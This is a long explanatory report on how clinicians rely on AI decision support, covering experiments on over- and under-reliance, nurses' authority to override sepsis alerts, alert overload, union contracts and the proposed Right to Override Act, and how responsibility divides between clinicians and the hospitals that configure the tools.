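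Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) found that clinicians diagnosed autism correctly 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) found that some radiology residents kept their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI output but changed how confident they were in that rating. They had found nothing new in the image, and their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

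Explanations have done little for clinicians' accuracy in the better experiments on medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas that had influenced its prediction. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Jabbour's group, which ran the abstention experiment, also tested clinicians with deliberately biased AI. Visual explanations did not eliminate the resulting loss of accuracy, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). A highlighted area may show a clinician where to look, but she still has to know what the disease looks like to judge whether the software is right.

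Citations seem easier to check, since a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

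The danger arose when a physician began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians in this position kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found the model's answer persuasive may have read its sources generously. Physicians also had good reason in general to trust a supported answer, and little reason to suspect the exceptions. Among the questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive source and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

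### Before or after the clinician's own reading

Hospitals could try to protect clinicians' judgment by hiding the AI's output until clinicians have recorded their own conclusions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with showing the AI's analysis first. Seventy US physicians received written cases and a customised version of GPT-4 that listed possible diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who worked alone first and then revised their answers scored 82%. The average without AI was 75%.

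The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, though the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about 90% on these cases, so bringing physicians closer to its answers tended to raise their scores. With a less accurate AI, the same order could lower them. The 75% figure came from the first answers of physicians who later revised them, so part of their 7-point gain may have come from reviewing the case a second time.

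The trial also exposed a problem with asking for the AI's opinion second. Physicians pasted in the case together with their own answers. The software was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but apparently it did not. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answers. A doctor might take such agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own answers. A simple remedy is for the software to produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers, then hide it until she has finished.

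The system listed five possible diagnoses, but the trial did not test a version that gave only one, so it can't show whether the longer list helped. Most of the prescribers whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed wanted several options when several drugs were defensible, but their preference isn't evidence that they would make better decisions that way.

### Information or a recommendation

The Shared CAIRE project examined how the form of AI advice affects a conversation with a patient. Its findings appear in a white paper by Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, with other members of the team. Twenty-one UK clinicians held mock consultations with actors playing patients. Diabetes specialists had to decide whether to start insulin, and obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the AI's output in advance and tested six arrangements:

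- no AI
- a recommendation alone
- relevant information, such as risk figures, with no recommendation
- information and a recommendation
- a conversation in which the AI and the patient agree on a decision, which the clinician can sign off or reject
- a conversation between the AI and the patient, which the clinician reads, along with recommendations, before seeing the patient

Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. Several liked having risk figures to talk through with the patient, because they could not remember the figures themselves, but they wanted to know where the numbers came from. They found a bare recommendation too black and white, and some said it ignored what mattered to the patient, such as the trauma of a previous birth. Transcripts of the AI's conversations took too long to read. Every clinician who could sign off a decision the patient had reached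 with the AI chose to see the patient instead.

Clinicians found it unsettling to disagree with the AI. In one scenario, the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a patient whose earlier caesarean ruled it out. An obstetrician who knew this said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." Lawton and colleagues call it "algorithmic deference" when someone follows an AI against their own judgment, for example to avoid legal blame. A clinician can do this without trusting the AI at all, so a more accurate confidence display would not prevent it.

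The pressure is sometimes in the right direction. One diabetes specialist would have preferred to continue with changes to the patient's lifestyle but felt pushed to start insulin, which both the AI and clinical guidance recommended in that scenario.

The patient actors could not compare the displays in the same way, because they mostly saw the clinician's behaviour and not the screen. Clinicians usually did not mention the AI, and most of the actors did not mind. They trusted the clinician and felt the conversation was about them, though a few wondered what else they had not been told.

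The project gives good reasons to offer clinicians information first, but it does not show that this leads to better decisions. Each clinician tried only three of the six arrangements, with a different patient each time. Outside clinicians who read the transcripts agreed with 73% of the outcomes, but that figure combines all the arrangements. Information can also steer a decision without a recommendation. For example, an obstetrician who sees the risk of the womb rupturing in labour but not the risks of surgery may lean towards a caesarean.

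### The formal last word

The radiologists in the 2023 experiment could enter any rating, but when the screen showed a wrong suggestion, the least experienced gave the correct rating only a fifth of the time. In a hospital, each case record would show a qualified radiologist's decision but not how much the display had influenced it.

A hospital can therefore leave the final decision to clinicians and still determine many of those decisions through what it shows them. Lawton and colleagues argue that policymakers should not assume that a human's final say resolves questions of safety and responsibility, and this evidence supports their argument. Whether the clinician should still take the blame is a separate question. To measure a display's influence, a hospital could ask clinicians to record their own reading of a sample of cases before the AI output appears, then track how often and in which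 direction they change it.

Evidence from practice is more reassuring, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a real-world trial that compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. The notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and a computer classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's conclusions. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions physicians would have reached without it, and an average across all patients would hide a few cases in which it misled physicians.

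### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists who started with a wrong answer rarely switched to the AI's correct one. The table compares their results with those of the physicians who saw citations and the pathology experts who estimated tumour cells.

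| Participants | Wrong answers corrected after correct advice | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who saw citations | 110 of 171 | 17 of 48 |
| Dermatologists | 139 of 1,384 | 82 of 569 |
| Pathology experts | 29 | 38 |

The dermatologists resisted wrong advice much better than the physicians who saw citations, but they missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. A display that made them more trusting would probably have raised the figures in both columns. Whether that helps patients depends on how often each kind of case arises. At the rates in the first row, clinicians gain a correct answer 64% of the time when the advice could help them and lose one 35% of the time when it could mislead them. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the advice does more good than harm when there are at least 11 chances to help for every 20 to mislead.

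Human changes to AI output sometimes make it worse. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, found that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Of the decisions they changed, 9% went from right to wrong even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners made such changes more often, so experience, which protects doctors from wrong advice, may also make them dismiss good advice.

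In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and their clinicians came much closer to the AI's score. This suggests that a structured comparison helped them use its advice.

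Somebody had already examined the patients in the written cases, chosen the relevant facts and typed them in, so these results do not show that hospitals should leave diagnosis to the software. On a ward, a clinician may reject advice that fits the record because the patient has just told her something that isn't in it.

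## Overrides and the authority of nurses, pharmacists and other qualified staff

A doctor can usually override an AI recommendation because of something her patient has just told her, but a nurse who hears the same thing may need permission. Hospitals decide which staff may override a recommendation and how much work an override takes.

### What an override setting controls

The hospital decides whether any nurse may dismiss an output, or only the charge nurse who runs the shift, or only a doctor. It also decides whether that person must give a reason and, if so, whether they tick one on a list or write it out. It can require a second signature, record overrides under each person's name, and bring them up at their next appraisal.

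Requiring a doctor's approval to override an alert can make the alert easier to follow than to reject, even for a nurse who is certain it is wrong. Suppose a sepsis protocol calls for a blood test that takes ten minutes, and skipping the test requires a doctor's approval, which takes twenty minutes to get on a busy night. The nurse saves ten minutes by doing a test she thinks is unnecessary. But if one click dismisses the alert and checking the patient takes ten minutes, a tired nurse has a reason to dismiss it without checking.

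Sometimes staff can't reach anyone with the power to override an AI system. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for a colleague who can override the software that assigns her shifts. In Utah's pilot, a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it to a physician, but that physician works with Doctronic.

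### When a nurse needs a doctor's approval

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the software had not accounted for his leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, she said she needed a physician's approval to depart from the protocol and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, although this exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his costs, and the test was negative.

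UC Davis disputed Beebe's account of the rules. It said the protocol was a recommendation, nurses should use their judgment and contact the physician, and nobody was disciplined for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care". If that is right, Beebe had more authority than she realised, but that authority did not help her patient. Even in the hospital's version, nurses were expected to contact the physician.

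Other nurses report similar restrictions. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices that they believed were not in patients' best interests. The union asked those nurses, about 250 people, whether they could override the software:

- 17% said they could.
- 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.
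- 31% said they could not.

In a 2024 survey of 2,300 union members, 29% said they could not override AI with their own judgment, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The union campaigns on this issue, and the survey does not establish whether the nurses or the software were right. It suggests that many nurses believe they lack the authority that hospitals say they have.

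Even a simple way to dismiss a sepsis alert might not have helped Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the alert flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

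By then, a senior colleague had told Hart to follow the alert, so he had to override a person as well as the software. He succeeded partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it.

### Alert volume and the Michigan pause

A nurse who is free to reject any alert may still not have time to consider them all. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The university had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

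*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the nurses' reports against alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems. It used a threshold score of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
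| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43%, but each nurse's alert workload rose more, because a nurse looks after a roughly fixed number of patients and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. If alerts were spread evenly, a nurse with five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one every day. This happened without any change to the threshold. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average.

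The researchers did not test whether the alerts were accurate. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short-staffed, and that many sepsis protocols are designed for bacterial infections and may not suit COVID-19. The pause may have removed some useful warnings. But the nurses were right that alerts had increased, and their reports led the hospital to act within weeks.

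Change can take much longer. UC Davis tried a chest sensor called BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit for about a year. Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses usually noticed the sickest patients' problems first. The hospital eventually decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

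### Nurses between the alert and the ward

Some hospitals send alerts to specially trained nurses, who decide which ones ward staff need to know about. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, does this with Advance Alert Monitor, a program that aims to warn staff up to 12 hours before a ward patient deteriorates. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* describes how Kaiser extended the program from two hospitals to 19 more. Kaiser removed the program's scores from ward clinicians' screens and had remote nurses monitor them instead. When an alert fires, a remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and contacts a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse.

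Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, found that patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert than patients in a comparison group (confidence interval 10% to 22%). The study was not randomised, and it evaluated the whole programme, so it cannot show how much the remote nurses contributed.

Hospital staff still get false alarms under this arrangement. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. His figure is an estimate, and Kaiser says it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. If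 he is right, bedside nurses cannot decline to evaluate an alert once the remote nurses have let it through.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina chose rapid response nurses for a similar role because earlier alerts had worn out frontline staff without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Sepsis Watch, which began running in the emergency department in November 2018. A rapid response nurse reviews the patients on a tablet or phone and calls the emergency physician about anyone with sepsis or at high risk of it. The nurse cannot move a patient to the treatment list until the attending physician independently confirms that the patient needs treatment.

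The first version of Duke's system let nurses "snooze" a patient, which hid the patient for 12 hours. Duke's designers replaced the snooze with a list of screened patients, so every patient stayed visible. This makes a mistaken dismissal easier to notice and correct than with the eight-hour mute that made Epic's alerts less useful in Boston.

Sendak and colleagues do not report whether Sepsis Watch improved patients' outcomes. Duke has kept the approach for a newer tool that predicts deterioration on other units. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that this tool sends 8.7 notifications a day to one charge nurse on the response team. One person can consider that many, though the nurse has other duties and each message gives only a risk category, without the reasons for it.

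Intermediary teams also have a drawback for ward nurses. A nurse who never sees the score does not have to override it, but she cannot cite it to persuade a reluctant doctor to come and look at her patient.

### Limits on how far staff may deviate

An employer can also limit how far staff depart from an algorithm's output. In the best-known example, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, a company owned by the US health insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so even one extra day would break the limit. If the limit applied to a worker's average instead, she could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays.

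Patients' families sued UnitedHealth, which denied that the algorithm decided coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. The judge did not decide whether the reports about the limit were true.

A target like this can discourage overrides without any change to the software. Staff can enter whatever length of stay they think is right, but each override makes the target harder to meet. Requiring a physician to review coverage decisions, as the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* proposes, would not solve the problem if the physician had the same target.

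### Laws and union agreements

The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would require employers to let health professionals override an AI output promptly when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not punish justified overrides with dismissal, a worse schedule or a poor appraisal, and fines for retaliation could reach $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

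The bill also covers people who make coverage decisions for insurers, so it would probably prevent an insurer from punishing a nurse for missing a target like the one STAT described. It would restrict the sharing of data about an individual's overrides. It would also require a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers to meet quarterly and review how the employer's policies were working.

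However, the bill would not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim over care they gave by overriding an output, and override data could be used in court. A nurse might therefore keep her job after an override and still face a lawsuit. As of August 2026, the latest action on the bill was its introduction in October 2025, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025). At least 47 states were considering a total of more than 250 bills on clinical AI in 2026, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions*.

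Some nurses already have protections through their unions. More than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group in New York City, went on strike in January 2026. The three-year contract that ended the strike won 93% of the vote, according to HealthDay's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a left-wing outlet critical of the deal, reports that the contract allows nurses to use clinical judgment when they disagree with an AI recommendation. Such a clause should help a nurse whose manager objects to an override, but it may do less for one whose hospital makes her wait for a doctor's signature.

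Other agreements give nurses a say before hospitals adopt software. The University of California's contract, which took effect in November 2025 and covers about 25,000 nurses, guarantees them a central role in choosing, designing and validating new technology, according to National Nurses United's *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract*. This could matter more than a right to override, because nurses could object to a compulsory blood test or compulsory doctor's signature before it becomes part of the protocol. Mission Hospital in North Carolina had gone further in 2024, agreeing not to use AI without the union's approval, according to the union.

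It is too early to say how well these agreements work, and their wording is already in dispute. In 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 nurses who reviewed records to show insurers that patients' care was necessary. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that the union blames new AI software and calls the layoffs a breach of the contract its members won after the strike. Montefiore says these claims are inaccurate. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the NewYork-Presbyterian contract requires only good-faith discussions if AI reduces staff numbers.

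### How accurate AI must be for a novice nurse

Protecting overrides may not help a new nurse who rarely disagrees with the software. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models this problem. If *A* is the software's accuracy and *R* is the share of its outputs that a nurse follows, then

error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*)

The model predicts that a novice doing a complex task with software that is right 70% of the time will follow about 88% of its outputs, which gives an error rate of about 26%. To get the error rate below 10%, the software must be right at least 89% of the time. The required accuracy is almost the same, 88%, when the user is a nurse with ten years' experience.

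These figures are not safety standards for nursing. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from experiments in which 3,502 members of the public used software to predict the outcomes of speed dates. The effects of experience and task complexity are assumptions, so the small gap between novices and experienced nurses is not evidence about real nurses. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative and puts more weight on the model's ranking of users and tasks.

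The formula also assumes that a nurse who overrides the software is always right. Tajima therefore adds a second version, in which *p* is the nurse's accuracy when she decides alone:

error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*)

In this version, following the software more often reduces errors when *A* is greater than *p*. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the nurse 70%. If easier overrides cut the share of outputs she follows from 90% to 60%, the error rate rises from 12% to 18%. If the accuracies are swapped, the error rate falls from 28% to 22%.

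### Do easy overrides discard good advice?

The first of those examples is a serious objection to easy overrides, and there is some evidence for it from sepsis care. The American Medical Association describes a study in which patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison group combined patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed, ignored or confirmed late. Slow responses to an alert tend to go with slow antibiotics, so the study does not show how much harm came from deliberate overrides.

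Tajima also cites an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed skin damage around wounds. Incorrect AI advice made decisions worse, as it did in the experiments on doctors, but correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold. Staff who routinely ignored the AI would have lost that benefit.

The second formula assumes that nurses are equally likely to reject right and wrong outputs, so it leaves out the knowledge that makes a good override useful. Hart, for example, rejected the protocol because he had seen a catheter. In the invented ward, setting A produces 28 true alerts and 192 false ones. If nurses dismiss half of each, they miss 14 cases of sepsis, and 12.7% of the patients they dismiss have it, the same share as among all the alerts. If they instead dismiss 150 false alerts and 2 true ones, only 1.3% of those patients have sepsis. Someone who would assess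 any patient with at least a 5% risk of sepsis should worry about the first pattern and welcome the second.

A hospital can find out which pattern it has by checking what happened to patients after staff dismissed alerts about them. Asking staff to pick a reason from a short list would help, since "already on antibiotics" and "no time" call for different responses. Nurses are more likely to tick "no time" honestly if the hospital does not use the answers in their appraisals.

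Making overrides harder for everyone would be a poor way to protect patients from inexperienced staff. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the *Wall Street Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. If so, requiring a doctor's signature for overrides would mostly obstruct experienced nurses. Experienced nurses can also be wrong, like the experienced endoscopists who changed correct decisions, but a quick call to a colleague who has seen the patient would catch some of those mistakes without making it easier to order the blood test than to override the algorithm.

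## Clinician responsibility and the control it requires

If a hospital raises its alert threshold and a sick patient scores just below it, the clinician receives no alert to override, and the records contain no warning that she rejected. If the patient is harmed, somebody still has to decide how far the clinician is to blame.

A doctor works two nights at the invented hospital that raised its sepsis threshold from 25 to 35 without telling the ward. On Monday the threshold is still 25. A man who had bowel surgery two days ago is feverish and slightly confused, and his score of 30 sets off an alert. The doctor reads it, attributes the fever to the operation and does not examine him. By morning the patient is in intensive care with sepsis.

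On Thursday the threshold is 35, but the doctor believes it is still 25. Another man has the same symptoms and the same score after the same operation. This time there is no alert. The doctor again attributes the fever to the operation, and this patient is also in intensive care by morning.

She made the same mistake twice, but many people would judge her less harshly for Thursday's mistake. Whether they should depends on which kind of responsibility they mean.

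### Four kinds of responsibility

*Causal responsibility* means that someone's act or omission helped cause the outcome. The doctor's decision not to examine the patient helped cause it on both nights. Whether the new threshold also did on Thursday depends on how she would have responded to an alert. Judging by Monday, the threshold may have made no difference, but one night is poor evidence. Suppose she overlooks 20% of such patients when there is an alert and 70% when there is none. If alerts never make her less likely to examine someone, then of every 70 patients she overlooks without an alert, she would have examined 50 with one, so the chance that the threshold made the difference for any one of them is 71%. If she overlooks 50% with an alert, the chance falls to 29%.

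*Moral responsibility* concerns whether she deserves blame, which usually depends on what she knew and could have done. On Thursday she took the lack of an alert as a sign that the score was below 25, which was weak evidence against sepsis. If the alert worked as well as Epic's would have in the Boston hospitals, a doctor who judged from the bedside that a patient had a 10% chance of sepsis should have lowered her estimate to about 4.6% when no alert appeared. That could bring a borderline patient below the risk at which she would examine him. The missing alert therefore reduces her blame for Thursday but does not remove it, because it was a poor reason to leave a feverish, confused man unexamined after bowel surgery.

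*Professional responsibility* is her duty to answer to her employer and her licensing body. She has to explain her decision, be honest with the patient and help the investigation. She has this duty equally for both nights, and having it does not mean she did anything wrong.

*Legal responsibility* concerns whether a court or regulator can impose consequences on her. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a patient who sues for negligence in England must prove that the defendant fell below the required standard and that this caused the harm. The patient must prove this on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. If statistics alone could settle the matter, a 71% chance that the threshold made the difference would be enough, but a 29% chance would not. At 29%, no single patient could prove that the hospital's change had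 deprived him of an examination, although it would have deprived 20 of every 70 patients she overlooked of one. A hospital can therefore be responsible for harm even when no court could attribute that harm to it.

### The control argument

Critics of current practice often reason along these lines:

1. It is fair to blame people only for things they knew about, or should have known about, and could control.
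2. Some settings take away a clinician's knowledge, her control or both.
3. Clinicians still have to answer for the result.
4. The people who choose those settings should therefore bear part of the responsibility.

Negligence law follows the rule about knowledge and control only loosely. It compares a doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same field and makes little allowance for inexperience, so a newly qualified doctor may be liable for failing at something beyond her ability. Berz defends this common standard because it lets people rely on one another without first checking each other's abilities. That is a good reason to compensate the patient, but it does not show that the doctor deserves blame. Ignorance does not always excuse a doctor. If the hospital had announced the new threshold and the doctor had deleted the message unread, she would be at fault for not knowing.

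She could have walked to the man's bed on either night, but the new threshold still reduced her control over whom she considered first, because she did not know how the hospital was now making that choice. Suppose she covers 80 patients during a 12-hour shift and a proper examination takes 15 minutes. Examining all of them would take 20 hours, so she has to choose whom to examine, and the alert influences whom she considers first.

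A more serious objection is that doctors have always relied on cut-offs they did not set. A laboratory measures troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and marks the result as high if it exceeds a limit the doctor had no part in choosing. Nobody thinks this excuses her from diagnosing a heart attack. One difference is that a laboratory normally reports the troponin level with the limit, so she can see when a result is only just normal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a pregnancy test gives only a positive or negative result and doctors rely on that too.

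Doctors can reasonably rely on laboratories because their tests perform in a known way and somebody is responsible for keeping them that way. If a laboratory raised its troponin limit by 40% and told nobody, most people would hold it partly responsible for the heart attacks that doctors then missed. The comparison therefore shows that doctors can fairly be held responsible for decisions that use other people's cut-offs, provided whoever sets the cut-offs is held responsible for them.

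Clinicians themselves give some support to the claim that they still have to answer for the result. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, held interviews and focus groups with 40 people at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients even though they relied on AI output, and they were unsure who would be liable if a system malfunctioned. However, most of the 28 clinicians worked in laboratories, and only six were doctors and two were nurses.

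Feeling liable is also different from being held liable. When an NHS hospital doctor is negligent, the trust normally pays the damages, though the doctor may still be investigated and her career may suffer. In a survey by LaRocco and colleagues, US prescribers held organisations more responsible than individuals for an AI agent's harmful prescription.

Holding the people who choose the settings responsible does not automatically help patients either. The supplier may have suggested the original threshold, a committee may have approved the new one, and an analyst may have typed it in, so each can blame the others. Liability could also distort the choice of threshold. A hospital that had to pay for every missed case but not for nurses' wasted time would have a reason to lower its threshold until staff stopped responding to alerts.

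These objections affect how to share responsibility more than whether to share it. The hospital's share also need not reduce the doctor's by the same amount, because both can be at fault for the same harm. On Thursday the doctor failed to examine a man who plainly needed it, and the hospital had not told her that its alert had changed.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen sets out when a clinician's involvement protects patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises its four conditions. The clinician needs

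- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- a practical ability to intervene.

On Monday the doctor had authority, knew the threshold and could have examined the patient. If she also had time, it is fair to hold her responsible. On Thursday she still had the authority to examine any patient, but she did not know the threshold and there was no output for her to challenge.

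Of the nurses in the previous section, Melissa Beebe, by her own account, lacked authority, and the Michigan nurses mainly lacked time. Adam Hart could intervene partly because a doctor was within earshot, which hospitals should not rely on.

A hospital can calculate whether a doctor has time to assess alerts independently. If she gets 20 alerts in a 12-hour night and needs 15 minutes to assess each one, the alerts take five hours. A hospital that cannot give her those five hours should not record each alert as independently reviewed.

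The commentary proposes building the conditions into every stage of a system's life, from purchase to withdrawal. The conditions rest on argument rather than experiment, and they leave open how much knowledge or time is enough. Doctors use MRI scanners, for example, without fully understanding them. To use a sepsis alert, a doctor probably needs to know the current threshold and roughly how many cases it misses, and to be told promptly when either changes. She doesn't need to know how the model calculates the score.

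### Criticisms of the "clinician in the loop"

Regulators often rely on a "clinician in the loop", who must review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues trace the idea to engineering and argue that in medicine it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It depends on clinicians who are already short of time and attention being able to catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. If they can't, calling them the final guarantors of the software's safety gives patients false assurance.

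In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, sees this as a problem of where governance takes place and describes three levels. A national body such as the Food and Drug Administration can review a product, a hospital can test it on its own patients, and the individual clinician then has to ensure that it works for the patient in front of her. Price argues that much of the burden falls on clinicians and that a growing body of research shows they are poorly prepared for it. He wants standards that account for how much clinicians and their circumstances vary. For instance, testing the software with an attentive specialist in a quiet room would be weak evidence that it is safe with a tired junior doctor.

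Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* Viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises. They consider human review more symbolic than protective, partly because time pressure and automation bias often reduce it to a quick approval. They also argue that AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

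A pattern of harm is hard to spot one patient at a time. At the Boston hospitals, the sepsis alert would have missed most of the youngest septic adults, but a doctor who saw two of those patients would have had no reason to suspect a pattern, however carefully she reviewed each alert. Only somebody with the records of all the patients could have found the pattern.

The *Lancet* researchers propose treating AI as one contribution among several to a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also point out that in many poorer countries one clinician may care for a very large number of patients, so a safeguard that needs a human to be constantly available is unrealistic and may add to the risk.

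None of these critics has shown that patients would be safer without a clinician's review. Clinicians in the experiments described earlier rejected some wrong advice, and the most experienced did so fairly often. The evidence is against relying on review as the only safeguard.

### The case for a finally responsible clinician

Berz offers the best defence of keeping the clinician legally accountable. She accepts that AI may outperform the average doctor at some tasks, but argues that this alone does not oblige a doctor to follow it. Negligence depends on whether a decision was reasonable given what a person could understand and act on at the time. A system that is more accurate on average may still be wrong about a particular patient or a minority of patients, and a clinician who has to justify her decision has a reason to look for such exceptions.

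Berz also warns that if nobody clarifies who is accountable, real authority may pass from clinicians to opaque systems shaped by commercial incentives. A doctor has professional duties to her patient, whereas a software company owes its first duties to its owners. The patient may also find it easier to hold the doctor to account. In a law firm's commentary, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) notes that the supplier of an AI tool may be in another country or insolvent by the time a patient tries to sue it.

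This defence is persuasive, but it does not support making the clinician solely responsible. Berz herself wants to move part of the burden of justification to those who design, approve and endorse the systems. In her framework, a doctor can have a duty to use or follow an AI tool only if an institution has validated it and the doctor has meaningful information about it. Some of that information must be available before the hospital adopts the tool, and some must accompany each output. By that standard, the hospital in the example undermined its own approval of the sepsis alert, because the information it had given staff about the tool was no longer true once the threshold changed.

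Part of the disagreement comes from the word "final". A clinician's final responsibility can mean that she decides last, after the software and everyone who configured it, or that she is responsible for everyone else's mistakes. Berz gives good reasons for the first arrangement, and the critics mostly object to the second.

### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

A "liability sink" is a person who absorbs legal claims for failures that were largely other people's. Phillips quotes a warning from Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit organisation that supports health professionals facing claims. A clinician who rejects a sound AI recommendation may be accused of negligence, while one who follows a bad recommendation may become "the obvious target for a damages claim". In both cases, the clinician may have little control over the system and limited understanding of it.

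Contracts can help create a liability sink. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer can easily add such a clause, but the clause does not give doctors the time or information to make those decisions well.

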